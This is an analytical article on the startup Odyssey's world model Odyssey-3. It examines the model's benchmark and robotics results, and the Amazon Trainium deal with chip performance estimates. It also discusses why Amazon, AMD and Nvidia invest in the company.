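WorldMark tests every model on the same routes. Because models accept different controls, a software adapter translates the routes into each model's own commands. WorldMark then scores the videos on nine measures, including how well they follow the controls and whether the world stays consistent. In the third-person categories, *WorldMark* (2026) compares only models with built-in support for that view, so a new model is compared with fewer others there.

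The overall score also combines abilities that can differ widely. In realistic third-person scenes, one rival, DreamX-World, has individual scores ranging from 26 to 97. A customer who needs a simulator to remember what is behind a door would want to see the memory score separately. The test mainly measures movement through a generated scene, and gives little information about how well a model predicts what happens when an object hits the floor.

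### Robot arms, humanoids and drones

Odyssey trained robot arms on tens of hours of demonstrations for particular tasks. The arms completed the tasks and recovered from mistakes that were not in the demonstrations, such as a missed grasp.

The robot's recovery from a missed grasp is more informative than the tasks it completed. A network that only copies demonstrations tends to fail after a miss, because human operators seldom miss and the demonstrations therefore contain few examples of what to do next. Once the cup has tipped over and the gripper has closed on nothing, every later movement in the demonstration is wrong. To recover, the system has to detect that the cup is not in the gripper and try again from a new position. It could have learned this from the general video, in which people often fumble things. That would support Odyssey's case for training on video first, whether or not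 the model has learned any physical law.

Popa does not report the arms' success rate or the number of attempts. Those numbers matter because a factory cannot use an arm that drops one item in ten, even if it recovers well on camera.

Flexion, which develops software for humanoid robots, has built control policies on Odyssey-3. According to Odyssey, these policies kept working when changes in lighting made the other systems in the test fail. The test shows that video from many places helps a robot recognise the same objects under different lighting, which is valuable in a real building. But lighting changes how a crate looks, not its weight or how it moves, so the test is weaker evidence about physics than one using a crate of unexpected weight would have been.

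Odyssey-3 also guided drones, extending its range of machines to ones that move in three dimensions. The drones flew indoors, though, away from wind and most of the other disturbances that make them hard to control.

Nvidia has similar results with its own Cosmos 3, which is newer than the Cosmos models in Odyssey's April table. Cosmos 3 combines a simulator with a system for choosing actions. Nvidia reports that, when it wrote its technical report, a version with further training ranked first on RoboArena, which compares control systems on real robots. Odyssey's robot tests do not include such a ranking. Nvidia also gives away the trained network, so a robotics company can try Cosmos 3 on its own machines before deciding whether to pay for Odyssey-3.

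### Driving in India, and driving learned in simulation

For its driving test, Odyssey trained a policy on about 20 hours of data and used it to drive a car on real roads in India. According to Simplify's profile, the backbone, the large world model, stayed frozen, meaning that its parameters did not change during this training. Any information the policy used about lorries, scooters and pedestrians therefore had to be in the model already or come from the 20 hours of data.

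This is good evidence that the model's knowledge transfers to driving. Cameron now argues that the industry was wrong to build driverless cars from separate narrow models for perception, prediction and planning. He says such cars can learn from hundreds of thousands of hours of driving and still stop in front of something unfamiliar. The comparison with 20 hours is less dramatic than it looks because Odyssey-3 also learned from general video, which may include a lot of driving.

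It also compares training data, not safety. If a car drives for 1,000 hours without a serious error, a standard statistical rule supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that serious errors happen less than about once every 333 hours (1,000 ÷ 3). A demonstration drive is far too short to show that the error rate is low enough for a robotaxi company to accept.

Another driving result is more relevant to Odyssey's business of selling simulations. Odyssey found that policies trained only in simulation drove about 77% as far before a human had to take over as policies trained on real footage. That means about 30% more takeovers over the same distance (1 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.3).

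That is a better test of a simulator than a video score, because it measures what a car learns there. A simulated braking distance that is 10% too short may hardly show in the picture, but a car trained on it will learn to brake late. At 77%, the simulation evidently contains most of what the policy needs for ordinary driving. A company might accept the shortfall if simulated hours are much cheaper than real ones, or it might use simulation for dangerous situations and real footage for the rest.

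The ratio does not show the distances themselves. It is the same for 1 kilometre and 770 metres as for 1,000 kilometres and 770 kilometres, but only the longer distances would be close to those of a usable product. The ratio also gives every intervention the same weight, whether the car hesitated at a junction or failed to notice a child.

### Grand Theft Auto and other games

Odyssey-3 also played *Grand Theft Auto V*, and Odyssey reported that what it learned there transferred to other games. Playing the original game is weak evidence of general ability, since the model may have learned the city's layout from the many recordings online. The transfer is more informative, because memorised street corners would be useless in another game, whereas a skill such as steering round an obstacle could be reused. Some of the transfer may come from conventions that games share, such as a camera behind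 the character and the same keys for walking. Moving a controller between two games is also easier than moving it from a game to a car, where a crash cannot be undone.

### The lamp

In December 2026 Cameron described a recent internal demonstration in which Odyssey told two robot arms to turn on a lamp. By 송's account, the model inferred that the lamp had to be plugged in first. One gripper could not turn the plug the right way, so it passed the plug to the other arm to turn, and the arms then finished the job. Cameron said nobody had instructed the model to do this and the behaviour had emerged from training.

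If it happened as described, the demonstration shows more than recovery from a missed grasp. The system had to connect an instruction about light with a loose plug, then use one arm to solve a problem the other could not. But this is a chief executive's account of a single success inside the company. Outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed, or whether the training recordings included people plugging in lamps and passing things from hand to hand.

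The lamp example also doesn't quite fit Cameron's own description of world models. He compares them to muscle memory, which lets people drive without thinking about their hands, and compares language models to deliberate reasoning. Working out that a lamp needs electricity seems more like reasoning. Cameron predicts that world models will have an equivalent of language models' reasoning within six months, so he may see the lamp as an early sign of it.

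The computation for one run cost about 20 cents. That works out to $12 an hour if a run took one minute, or $2.40 an hour if it took five, excluding the cost of the arms. Cameron expects the computing cost to fall as Odyssey learns to run the model more efficiently.

He also expects robots to keep using models in the cloud, through a factory's own network or a satellite link such as Starlink, because a model small enough to fit in the machine would be less capable. A short delay does no harm in a lamp, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, and losing the connection at that speed is dangerous. The case for the cloud is therefore much stronger for slow household robots than for cars, unless the car has a smaller system on board that can take over.

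### Have the models learned physics?

Cameron argued in April that a world model has to learn physics because its simulation would otherwise drift or collapse. This is partly right, since a model that moves a cup slightly wrongly in each frame will soon have the cup in an impossible place. But a simulation can also be stable and wrong. For example, waterfalls in Odyssey's Minecraft model before PROWL stayed sharp but stopped flowing.

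*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), which introduced the original Physics-IQ benchmark, found this kind of failure across the field. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT tested six video generators, including Sora and Runway, and concluded that physical understanding was "severely limited, and unrelated to visual realism". The scores of newer models suggest that physical understanding is becoming less limited, but the finding about visual realism is still a good reason to distrust impressive clips.

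The researchers claimed that a model could solve their benchmark only with a deep understanding of physical principles. That claim is too strong. A cup falls 75 centimetres from a table in

t = √(2h/g) = √(1.5 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.39 seconds,

where h is the height and g the strength of gravity. On the Moon, where g is 1.6, it would take about 0.97 seconds. A model that had learned the law could give both answers if it knew the value of g. A model that had watched a million things fall on Earth could imitate 0.39 seconds very accurately and know nothing about the Moon. All 66 experiments took place on Earth, so both models could score well.

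The dispute matters commercially because a warehouse robot has to handle wet floors and boxes that are heavier than they look. A model that only imitates its training video may fail in such situations without any visible warning in the picture it generates. How often it fails depends on how closely the situation resembles something in that video.

Odyssey's researchers have pointed out another weakness, in rival models. Sadeghi (2026), in *Introducing CaliBench*, asked whether video models get the odds right when an outcome is uncertain. The team generated 32 videos of each of nine scenes, such as a rolling die, a roulette wheel and a ball dropping through a board of pegs, with six models. They measured the error with the total variation distance,

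TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of videos that end in outcome i and qᵢ is the true probability. It is 0 for perfect odds and 1 when the model produces only impossible outcomes. Google's Veo 3.1 produced the same face of the die every time, which gives ½ × (5/6 + 5 × 1/6) = 0.83. A fair die would not score exactly 0 either. With only 32 rolls, chance alone would give about 0.16 on average, so the team also tested whether each gap was larger than chance could explain.

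In the board of pegs, a ball should land in the central bin 24.6% of the time, but most models put it there far more often. The team could get more variety by turning down a setting that makes the video follow its prompt closely, but this made more of the videos unreadable, with extra balls or a pendulum that came apart.

A simulator with this fault would be dangerous for testing cars. If a pedestrian at the kerb steps out once in a hundred times, but the model always generates the most likely outcome, the car will pass a thousand simulated pedestrians without one stepping out. Sadeghi makes the same argument. None of the six models was Odyssey's, but the distillation that lets a model run in real time often reduces the variety of what it generates, so Odyssey's models could well have the same problem.

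The best reply to the sceptics is that Odyssey-3 now works in machines, where realistic visuals can't make up for a gripper missing a cup. The control policies learn from tens of hours of data and recover from new mistakes, so they must be getting useful information about objects and motion from somewhere. Video is the most likely source, because the model was frozen in the Indian test.

But controlling a machine is easier in one respect than simulating it. A robot's camera keeps supplying real views, so a wrong prediction lasts only until the next view arrives. In the earlier toy calculation, a model that keeps 99.9% of its fidelity per frame has about 5% left after two minutes of running on its own output. If a real view replaced the prediction every second, fidelity would never fall below about 97%. A model can therefore be good enough to guide an arm but unreliable as a two-minute simulation.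 The 77% result for driving is the only one of Odyssey's control tests that measures a simulation directly. We can learn little about the one pedestrian in a hundred from an average distance between interventions.

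## What does the Amazon deal provide, and does Trainium suit the work?

Amazon will supply Odyssey with cloud computing and Trainium chips, and the two companies will work together on research and sales. By December 2026 Odyssey had trained Odyssey-3 on the current chip, Trainium3, so the hardware can evidently handle a large world model. It is less clear whether Trainium does this more cheaply than Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Odyssey reported a 3.5-fold improvement in performance per dollar, but the published report gives no baseline for that figure.

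### What the two companies agreed

In the June press release, Odyssey named AWS as its preferred cloud provider and said it would use Trainium "in addition to other chips". The planned "go-to-market efforts" probably mean joint selling, in which Amazon's sales staff could, for example, recommend Odyssey's models to a robotics company that already rents computers from AWS.

The research includes optimising Odyssey's models for Amazon's chips, according to Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect. For this, Odyssey's researchers work with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs the chips, while Odyssey rents its computers from another part of Amazon. Since December 2025 Annapurna has belonged to an organisation that reports directly to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) explain in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*.

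Cameron added on the web page about the round that Odyssey would be "among a small number of companies with access to the latest Trainium chips". AWS had launched Trainium3 six months earlier and offers it for rent on its website, so Odyssey may be getting a guaranteed supply or early access to later chips.

Neither company has disclosed how much Odyssey must spend at AWS, what it pays or how long the agreement lasts. "Preferred" has no standard meaning, so the contract could guarantee AWS a minimum share of Odyssey's computing budget or only give it the chance to match a rival's offer. Amazon has been more specific about OpenAI, a much bigger customer, which it says committed to using about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

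The deal doesn't tie Odyssey to one chip. Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Max on several hundred Nvidia B200 GPUs, as Cameron wrote in April, and it can keep renting Nvidia hardware without leaving AWS. AWS CEO Matt Garman said on 1 December that the company would install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, also reports that AWS began that day to rent out servers with Nvidia's newest chips, Vera Rubin.

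### How a Trainium3 chip works

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In a model like Odyssey-3, each patch of a picture is a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that list by large tables of parameters, also called weights.

A Trainium3 chip has eight cores, and each core has a grid of 128 × 128 small units built for this operation. The core first loads a block of numbers into the grid, for example some of the weights, and then streams the other matrix across it. Every unit multiplies the passing number by the one it holds, and the grid adds up the products. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* gives the grid's speed as 2.4 billion cycles per second, so one core performs

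128 × 128 × 2 × 2.4 billion ≈ 79 trillion operations per second,

where the 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Eight cores would make about 630 trillion. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives a slightly higher total of 671 trillion for 16-bit numbers, without explaining the difference.

With 8-bit numbers, each unit performs four multiplications per cycle, which raises the total to 2,517 trillion. Eight bits offer limited precision, so the chip uses a format called MXFP8, in which each group of 32 numbers shares a scale factor. This preserves precision in a group of very small values even if other groups contain large ones.

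The grid can run at full speed only if data reaches it fast enough. Each core has 32 megabytes of fast memory beside the grid and another 2 megabytes for collecting results. A large model's weights and KV cache are far too big to fit there, so they stay in 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips next to the processor that deliver 4.9 terabytes per second. While the grid works on one block, separate engines copy the next into the fast memory. Other units handle operations that are not matrix multiplications, such as the exponentials that attention requires.

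A model that needs several chips also depends on the links between them. Trainium2 connected 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 block, where data often had to pass through other chips. Trainium3 sends data through switches instead. SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm, associates this change with better performance for the money. Up to 144 of the new chips form one system, called an UltraServer. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*, it has up to 4.4 times the performance of its predecessor. About half of that gain comes from the number of chips (144 ÷ 64 = 2.25) and the rest from faster 8-bit arithmetic in each chip (2,517 ÷ 1,299 = 1.94). In 16-bit arithmetic, Trainium3 is hardly faster than Trainium2, at 671 trillion operations per second against 667 trillion.

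Nvidia's GPUs also have matrix units and fast memory, but a scheduler in the GPU switches between many small tasks as their data arrive. Trainium instead follows a sequence that a compiler has planned in advance, according to Tom's Hardware. This should suit a world model, which repeats almost the same calculation for every latent.

### Rewriting the software

Engineers usually write neural networks in PyTorch, a free toolkit, and leave the individual operations to kernels, small programs written for a particular kind of chip. Nvidia's kernels use its CUDA software. Amazon's equivalent of CUDA is Neuron, and AWS says existing PyTorch code runs on it without changes.

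That may be true of a standard network, but Odyssey designed its own KV cache and combines local with global attention. It probably wrote special kernels to make these fast on Nvidia's chips. Those kernels wouldn't run on Trainium, so its engineers would have had to write new ones in NKI, Amazon's language for writing Trainium kernels.

Porting an Nvidia kernel to Trainium takes more than translating the code, because a fast kernel has to suit the layout of the chip. To use Trainium3's 8-bit mode, for example, an engineer has to take four numbers that are 128 places apart in a matrix and store them side by side. The scale factors go into a separate table with its own layout. Nvidia kernels don't need to arrange their data this way, and a clumsy rearrangement could take more time than the faster multiplication saves.

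In *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) describe training models on Trainium3 for a few weeks. They liked it and found that it now runs PyTorch in the normal way, but they hit several bugs and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They explain that Trainium used to suit finished models better than research because a finished model's design rarely changes, while researchers try many designs and need software that supports all of them. Odyssey is mostly a research company, so it is exposed to this weakness.

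Odyssey seems to have coped well with Trainium. Diamant told Amazon's news site that Odyssey had optimised its model with very little help: "They just went ahead and did it." Diamant has an interest in making Trainium look easy to use, but the dates support his account. Odyssey was already getting good results on Trainium3 in June and launched Odyssey-3 on 8 October, as Popa reported.

Rewriting kernels is also getting easier. At its re:Invent conference in December, AWS described how it trains AI models to do this. A model tries different ways to speed up a piece of code and is scored on how fast each version runs, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

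### A roofline estimate for one denoising step

A roofline estimate shows whether memory or arithmetic limits a calculation. The chip can read data and calculate at the same time, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Odyssey used such estimates in designing Odyssey-2 Max.

Odyssey-3 has 14 billion parameters, but Odyssey has not published most of the other numbers the estimate needs. These are assumptions:

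- The weights take two bytes each, and the chip runs at its published peak speed for one user.
- The encoder shrinks a 1280 × 720 picture eightfold in each direction, and the network groups the result into 2 × 2 patches. That makes 80 × 45 = 3,600 patches per latent.
- Each patch requires two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

Reading the weights once takes

14 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 4.9 trillion bytes per second ≈ 5.7 milliseconds,

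and the arithmetic for one denoising step takes

2 × 14 billion × 3,600 ÷ 671 trillion per second ≈ 150 milliseconds.

Reading the weights fits easily into a 40-millisecond frame. The arithmetic for one denoising step takes almost four times as long as the frame, so a model with four steps would need 600 milliseconds. If each latent covers four frames of video, as in the research model that Odyssey built for Minecraft, the time available rises to 160 milliseconds, and Odyssey would need at least four chips per user. With 8-bit numbers, a step takes 40 milliseconds and four steps take 160, so one chip would be enough only if it ran at peak speed the whole time.

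If the model has 40 layers, 5,120 numbers in each key and each value, and a window of 21 latents, attention to earlier latents adds about 223 trillion operations per step, more than twice the 101 trillion for the weights. Completing both computations for four steps within 160 milliseconds would use the full capacity of twelve chips in 16-bit arithmetic, or a little over three in 8-bit. The KV cache would fill 62 gigabytes, so one chip could hold the weights and one user's history, but not a second user's.

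The true numbers are probably lower. Odyssey's mixture of local and global attention should reduce the computation needed for the history, and a stronger encoder that shrinks the picture sixteenfold in each direction would cut the patches to 900 and the 150 milliseconds to 38. Even then, arithmetic would take much longer than reading the weights, which becomes the slower step only below about 137 patches (671 ÷ 4.9).

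By contrast, when a language model of the same size writes one token for one user, reading all its weights takes 5.7 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes only 0.04 milliseconds. Chips that are good for chatbots are therefore not necessarily good for Odyssey, which needs as much arithmetic as possible for its money.

### Trainium3 beside Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra

Blackwell Ultra is a slightly later version of the B200 that Odyssey used for Odyssey-2 Max. The table gives rounded figures from the manufacturers and excludes the extra speed that both advertise for matrices with many zeros. The last two rows use the estimate above and leave out attention.

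| | Trainium3 | Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 671 | about 2,500 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 2,517 | about 5,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of that memory | 4.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Speed of links to other chips | 2.56 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Chips in one linked system | 144 | 72 |
| One denoising step, 16-bit | 150 ms | 40 ms |
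| One denoising step, 8-bit | 40 ms | 20 ms |

Each Nvidia chip is far more powerful than Amazon's Trainium3. Amazon compensates by using more chips per system, and Tom's Hardware points out that a full Trainium3 system matches Nvidia's in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, it has only about half the power, at 97 quadrillion operations per second against 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's.

Whether Trainium suits Odyssey depends partly on how much of its work Odyssey can do in 8 bits. The coarser rounding adds a small error to each prediction, which is a risk in long rollouts. Odyssey has not disclosed which number format it uses.

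Garman said that servers with the Vera Rubin chip were about two and a half times as fast as those with Blackwell Ultra at running models, and nearly twice as fast at training them.

Odyssey rents its chips, so it should care more about speed per dollar, where the evidence for Amazon is better, than about speed per chip. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real sessions of AI coding agents on several kinds of accelerator. Trainium3 performed better relative to its cost of ownership than all the others except Vera Rubin. Amazon's engineers helped validate the experiments, but SemiAnalysis, which published them, makes its benchmark code public.

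The result only partly applies to Odyssey. Coding agents run on language models, and Trainium3 did well partly because it reaches its full memory speed even when it fetches data in small pieces. Odyssey's models depend more on arithmetic. The comparison also uses the cost of owning the chips, while Odyssey pays Amazon's rental price.

### The results from re:Invent

Odyssey presented its experience with Trainium at re:Invent in Las Vegas. According to 송, Odyssey had trained Odyssey-3 on Trainium3, and the two companies had raised utilisation above 85% in the most arithmetic-heavy part of the computation. They also reported the 3.5-fold improvement in performance per dollar.

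Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. In June, Amazon had reported 80% for an Odyssey model on Trainium3, and said the industry considers 40% to 50% well optimised. The December figure of 85% may not be an improvement, because it covers only the heaviest part of the work. If that part took 80% of the running time and the chips did almost no useful arithmetic in the rest, overall utilisation would be about 68% (0.85 × 0.8).

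Both figures are plausible. In a talk summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Jonathan Gray of Anthropic, one of Trainium's biggest users, showed kernels that kept the matrix grid 90% busy. A world model also helps keep the grid busy because it processes thousands of patches at once and can process many frames together in training, so the grid always has large matrices to work on. Diamant adds that Trainium can sustain 80% in long runs without overheating, and that many competing chips cannot.

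But a chip with high utilisation can still be slow or expensive. At 80% utilisation, Trainium3 performs 537 trillion useful 16-bit operations per second, while a Blackwell Ultra at 45% performs 1,125 trillion, about twice as many. High utilisation is also easier to reach on Trainium3, because it needs to perform only 137 16-bit operations for each byte it reads from memory to stay fully busy, compared with about 312 for Blackwell Ultra. Amazon concluded from the 80% figure that Odyssey gets nearly twice as much useful computation per dollar as is typical. That follows only if a dollar buys the same peak speed on both kinds of chip, and Amazon gave no prices.

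The 3.5-fold improvement could refer to at least two comparisons. One is with Odyssey's own first version on Trainium3. On the same chip at the same price, a rise to 85% utilisation would be a 3.5-fold improvement if utilisation started at about 24%. A starting point that low would be unremarkable for software only just moved from Nvidia. This reading fits 송's wording best, since the article describes both figures as improvements the companies had achieved.

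The other possibility is a comparison with Nvidia. If both chips used 16-bit numbers and the GPU ran at 45%, an hour on Trainium3 would have to cost about a seventh as much as an hour on a Blackwell Ultra, which is hard to believe. If Odyssey used 8-bit numbers on Trainium and compared the result with its older 16-bit software on Nvidia, the Trainium3 hour could cost a little over half as much. That is quite possible, but much of the gain would come from the change of number format, which Odyssey could also have made on Nvidia's chips.

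The first comparison would show that Odyssey's engineers are good at optimising for Trainium, but only the second would show that leaving Nvidia saved money. 송 reports only that Odyssey trained on Trainium3, so it is unclear which chips run Odyssey-3 for customers.

### Decart was there earlier

Cameron wrote in the post about the round that Odyssey was "the first world model company to receive this level of support from Amazon". Another world model company, Decart, used Trainium before Odyssey did. Decart released a playable imitation of Minecraft, generated frame by frame, in 2024, and had its real-time video models running on Trainium3 by December 2025. Amazon's article about Odyssey mentions Decart as another lab that trains on the chips.

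The claim therefore depends on what "this level" means. Amazon invested in Odyssey and promised to help sell its models, and it may not have done both for Decart. Engineering help is very unlikely to be the difference, because Diamant praised Odyssey for needing so little of it.

Decart's results are useful evidence for Odyssey because Decart's workload is much closer to Odyssey's than a coding agent's is. AWS quotes Dean Leitersdorf, Decart's chief executive, on early tests in which Trainium produced up to four times as many frames as "top GPUs" at twice the cost efficiency. The delay fell from 40 milliseconds to 10. If the first two numbers come from the same test, the Trainium set-up cost twice as much as the GPUs, which accounts for part of the extra speed. Twice the cost efficiency would still be a large saving for a company that computes every frame live.

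Leitersdorf did not name the GPUs or the size of the model. Decart may also have used a much smaller network than Odyssey-3, and a small network benefits more from Trainium's fast memory because a larger share of its data fits in it.

### Trainium3SR and Trainium4

Trainium3SR, the new chip that AWS presented as the fastest at re:Invent, will probably do little for Odyssey's video. It pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps its data in very fast on-chip memory. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Trainium3SR raised the output of Ergo, Amazon's new language model, from 400 tokens per second to as many as 2,200. AWS offers the chip only in a limited preview for now.

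A language model gains so much because it spends most of its time reading weights. In the roofline estimate, a world model spends 5.7 milliseconds reading its weights and 150 milliseconds calculating, so faster memory would not shorten the step. Trainium3SR could help with smaller jobs around the model, such as running a language model that turns a spoken request into instructions for a robot. It might also speed up sound generation if each step contains few enough patches.

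Trainium4 matters more because AWS expects it to be nine times as fast as Trainium3 in 16-bit arithmetic and five times as fast in 8-bit, with five times the memory speed and twice the memory capacity. In the estimate, the arithmetic for the weights falls from 150 milliseconds per step to about 17. Including attention, one user would need two chips instead of twelve, with no loss of precision. AWS has raised its goals for the chip since 2025, when it aimed for six times Trainium3's computing performance and four times its memory speed.

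The chip will also be able to compress a KV cache. In AWS's tests, this shrank the cache by a factor of 3.54 with almost no effect on quality. The 62 gigabytes in the example would shrink to 17.5, so Odyssey could store a much longer history for each user or serve more users per chip. Odyssey would have to check that the small losses in quality stay harmless over a long rollout.

Garman expects the first Trainium4 systems in the second half of 2027. Until then, Odyssey can rent Vera Rubin from the same cloud, so Amazon will have to keep Trainium3 cheap enough to compete. Amazon also plans to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers from 2027, according to Xie and colleagues. A factory that wants to run its robots' model on site could then buy chips that Odyssey has already written the software for.

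## Why do chipmakers and a cloud company fund their own customer?

Amazon owns part of Odyssey and also rents it computers. An investor in this position can profit from both its shares and its sales to the start-up. The start-up spends part of the money it raised on the investor's chips or cloud services, and the investor counts this spending as revenue. If the product works well, the investor can cite the start-up when it sells to similar companies. The investor's engineers also learn early what chips need to do to run a new kind of program, which helps because chips take years to design.

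### Following $100 through the loop

Suppose a chipmaker buys $100 of new shares in a start-up, and the start-up spends, say, $60 of that on the chipmaker's chips. AMD's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 54% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Verdict (2026). At that margin, the chips would cost the chipmaker $27.60 to supply.

| Event | Where the chipmaker records it | Amount |
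|---|---|---|
| It buys the shares | Balance sheet, as an investment | $100 |
| It sells the chips | Income statement, as revenue | $60 |
| It pays for making the chips | Income statement, as a cost | $27.60 |
| A later round values the shares 50% higher | Income statement, as a gain on investments | $50 |

Buying the shares does not reduce the chipmaker's profit, because it has only exchanged cash for another asset. The sale then adds $60 to revenue, although the cash came from the chipmaker in the first place. Its net outlay is

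$100 − $60 + $27.60 = $67.60

for shares priced at $100. If the start-up fails, the chipmaker writes off the $100, but the $60 stays in the revenue it reported earlier.

Accounting rules restrict this a little. In the United States, a supplier that pays a customer more for something than it is worth must subtract the excess from its own revenue. If the shares were really worth $80, the chipmaker could report only $40 of revenue. But the best evidence of a start-up's share value is usually the price in the same funding round.

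The loop can also raise that price. If the start-up would not otherwise have bought the chips, the chipmaker breaks even on a $100 investment when the shares are worth only $67.60. It can therefore pay up to 48% more than the shares are worth without losing money, unlike an investor that sells nothing to the start-up.

### Amazon: a customer that isn't a chatbot

Amazon's best-known Trainium customers make language models. When Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic, it said that Anthropic uses the chips to train and run its Claude models and works closely with Annapurna Labs. OpenAI's two gigawatts of Trainium capacity are part of a partnership in which Amazon will invest $50 billion.

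These deals do little to reassure a robotics company that wants to generate video or control machines, because world models make different demands on a chip. Amazon can point to Odyssey as an example of that kind of customer, and it has done so in an article on its news site in June and at re:Invent in December.

Odyssey could also bring other customers to AWS. More than ten physical AI companies license its technology, according to 송. If they run the models on AWS, Amazon earns money from businesses it did not have to fund. Amazon may eventually use the technology itself, since it operates a huge fleet of warehouse robots and owns the robotaxi company Zoox. The agreement announced in June, however, was about computing, research and sales.

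Revenue from Odyssey is very unlikely to be the main reason for the investment, since the whole $310 million round is 0.6% of what Amazon is putting into OpenAI. Annapurna may gain more from what it learns from Odyssey, because it has to decide how much arithmetic capacity and how much memory to build into its next chips.

### AMD: from small investor to owner of a rival

AMD has the most obvious need for new customers. It "remains a distant second to Nvidia" in AI accelerators, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer's AI start-up World Labs* (2026). AMD's *Advancing AI by Investing in the Innovators Shaping the Future* states that the company's venture arm has invested over $2 billion in AI and has more than 70 companies in its portfolio. That is an average of roughly $29 million per company. If AMD invested that much in Odyssey, it bought about 2% of the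 company.

Odyssey does not appear to have announced any purchase of AMD's Instinct accelerators. AMD's earlier investment in World Labs, the company behind Marble and Atlas, gives a better idea of what AMD may hope for. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (March 2026) describes a plan for World Labs to use more Instinct accelerators and for AMD to help it optimise its software and find customers. AMD had invested twice by then, and the two companies had begun a technical partnership in 2025, according to *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (Dina, 2026).

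On 28 September 2026, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in AMD shares. *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략* (권, 2026), citing AMD's filing with the US securities regulator, reports that the purchase closed on 13 November, when AMD issued 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' owners. If those shares covered the whole price, they were valued at about $547 each. AMD's share price had nearly tripled during the year, so paying in shares was relatively cheap. World Labs cost less than 1% of AMD's value of about $1 trillion.

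AMD's purchase of World Labs brought it a team of about 70 people, including robotics specialists who had joined World Labs in July when it bought the start-up SceniX. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded and led World Labs, became AMD's chief scientist and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su. The team will continue its own research and work with AMD's engineers on future hardware and software, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

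Robots offer AMD a second market besides data centres. It already sells Xilinx's programmable chips, which many robots contain, and it recently introduced a line of processors designed for robots. Atlas can build a virtual copy of a warehouse from a few photographs and simulate moving objects such as conveyor belts (Deutscher, 2026, *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*). A robot maker could use AMD's accelerators to train a robot in that copy, then put AMD's processors in the robot.

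The purchase gives AMD, a minority shareholder in Odyssey, a conflict of interest, because it now owns all of a company whose newest model is of the same general type as Odyssey's. Investors in a start-up usually receive regular financial reports and sometimes hear about technical plans before the public does. Start-ups can write contracts that let them withhold such information from competitors, but it is not known whether Odyssey did so. Without that protection, Odyssey would take a risk by showing AMD's engineers an unreleased model to get help with AMD's chips.

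AMD still has reasons to keep its shares. If Odyssey's video-based approach succeeds, the shares will rise in value and there will be another large buyer of accelerators. But AMD has less reason than before to buy Odyssey outright, because it now has its own research team.

AMD's purchase of World Labs shows Odyssey's other shareholders how profitable a sale to a chipmaker can be. World Labs had raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation only seven months earlier. AMD paid 64% more than that valuation, or 37% more if the $5 billion did not include the new money. Nvidia had invested in the same round, and since AMD paid in shares, Nvidia presumably received some stock in its main rival. Small shareholders usually have little choice in such a sale, because investment agreements often oblige them to sell on the terms the majority accepts.

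### Nvidia: supplier, shareholder and competitor

Nvidia made the chips on which Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Max, and it has owned shares in the company since at least February 2026. Nvidia also gives away Cosmos 3, a competing family of world models. Cosmos 3 has versions with 64 billion, 16 billion and 4 billion parameters, compared with Odyssey-3's 14 billion. Nvidia says the licence allows companies to adapt the models to their own robots and data.

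Nvidia can afford to give the models away because it makes its money from hardware. The smallest version of Cosmos 3 fits on Nvidia's Jetson computers, which robot makers build into their machines. Axios interprets the strategy as an attempt to get developers to start with Nvidia's models and infrastructure. Odyssey sells its models, so a free alternative limits what it can charge. A robotics company will pay only if Odyssey-3 saves it more in data, engineering or computing than the licence costs.

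The two companies already compete for the same kinds of customers. NVIDIA says Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Doosan Robotics and the carmakers Li Auto and Xiaomi are building on its models. Samsung's venture arm also invested in Odyssey in February. NVIDIA says Cosmos 3 ranks first in the image-to-video category of Physics-IQ, but the papers on LingBot-Video and StrucPhysVideo report higher scores for those models.

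Owning shares in Odyssey makes sense for Nvidia even though their models compete. If customers choose Nvidia's Cosmos 3, they will probably run it on Nvidia's chips. If they choose Odyssey-3, Nvidia gains through its shares and may still sell the chips. Nvidia loses most if Odyssey succeeds and runs everything on Amazon's Trainium chips, so it has a reason to maintain a good relationship with Odyssey.

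### Was the round a vote against Nvidia?

The Next Web wrote that the round "reads like a vote against the market leader" and connected it with a wider search for alternatives to Nvidia. The investor list that Odyssey published in June gives this some support. Of the six investors named, Amazon and AMD design competing accelerators, and GV's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google, which designs the TPU.

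But GV already owned shares when Odyssey was making film tools, so we can infer little about chips from its decision to invest again. The other three, Natural Capital, EQT and In-Q-Tel, don't make accelerators. Amazon is one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Nvidia probably took part in the round too, as The Irish Times reported.

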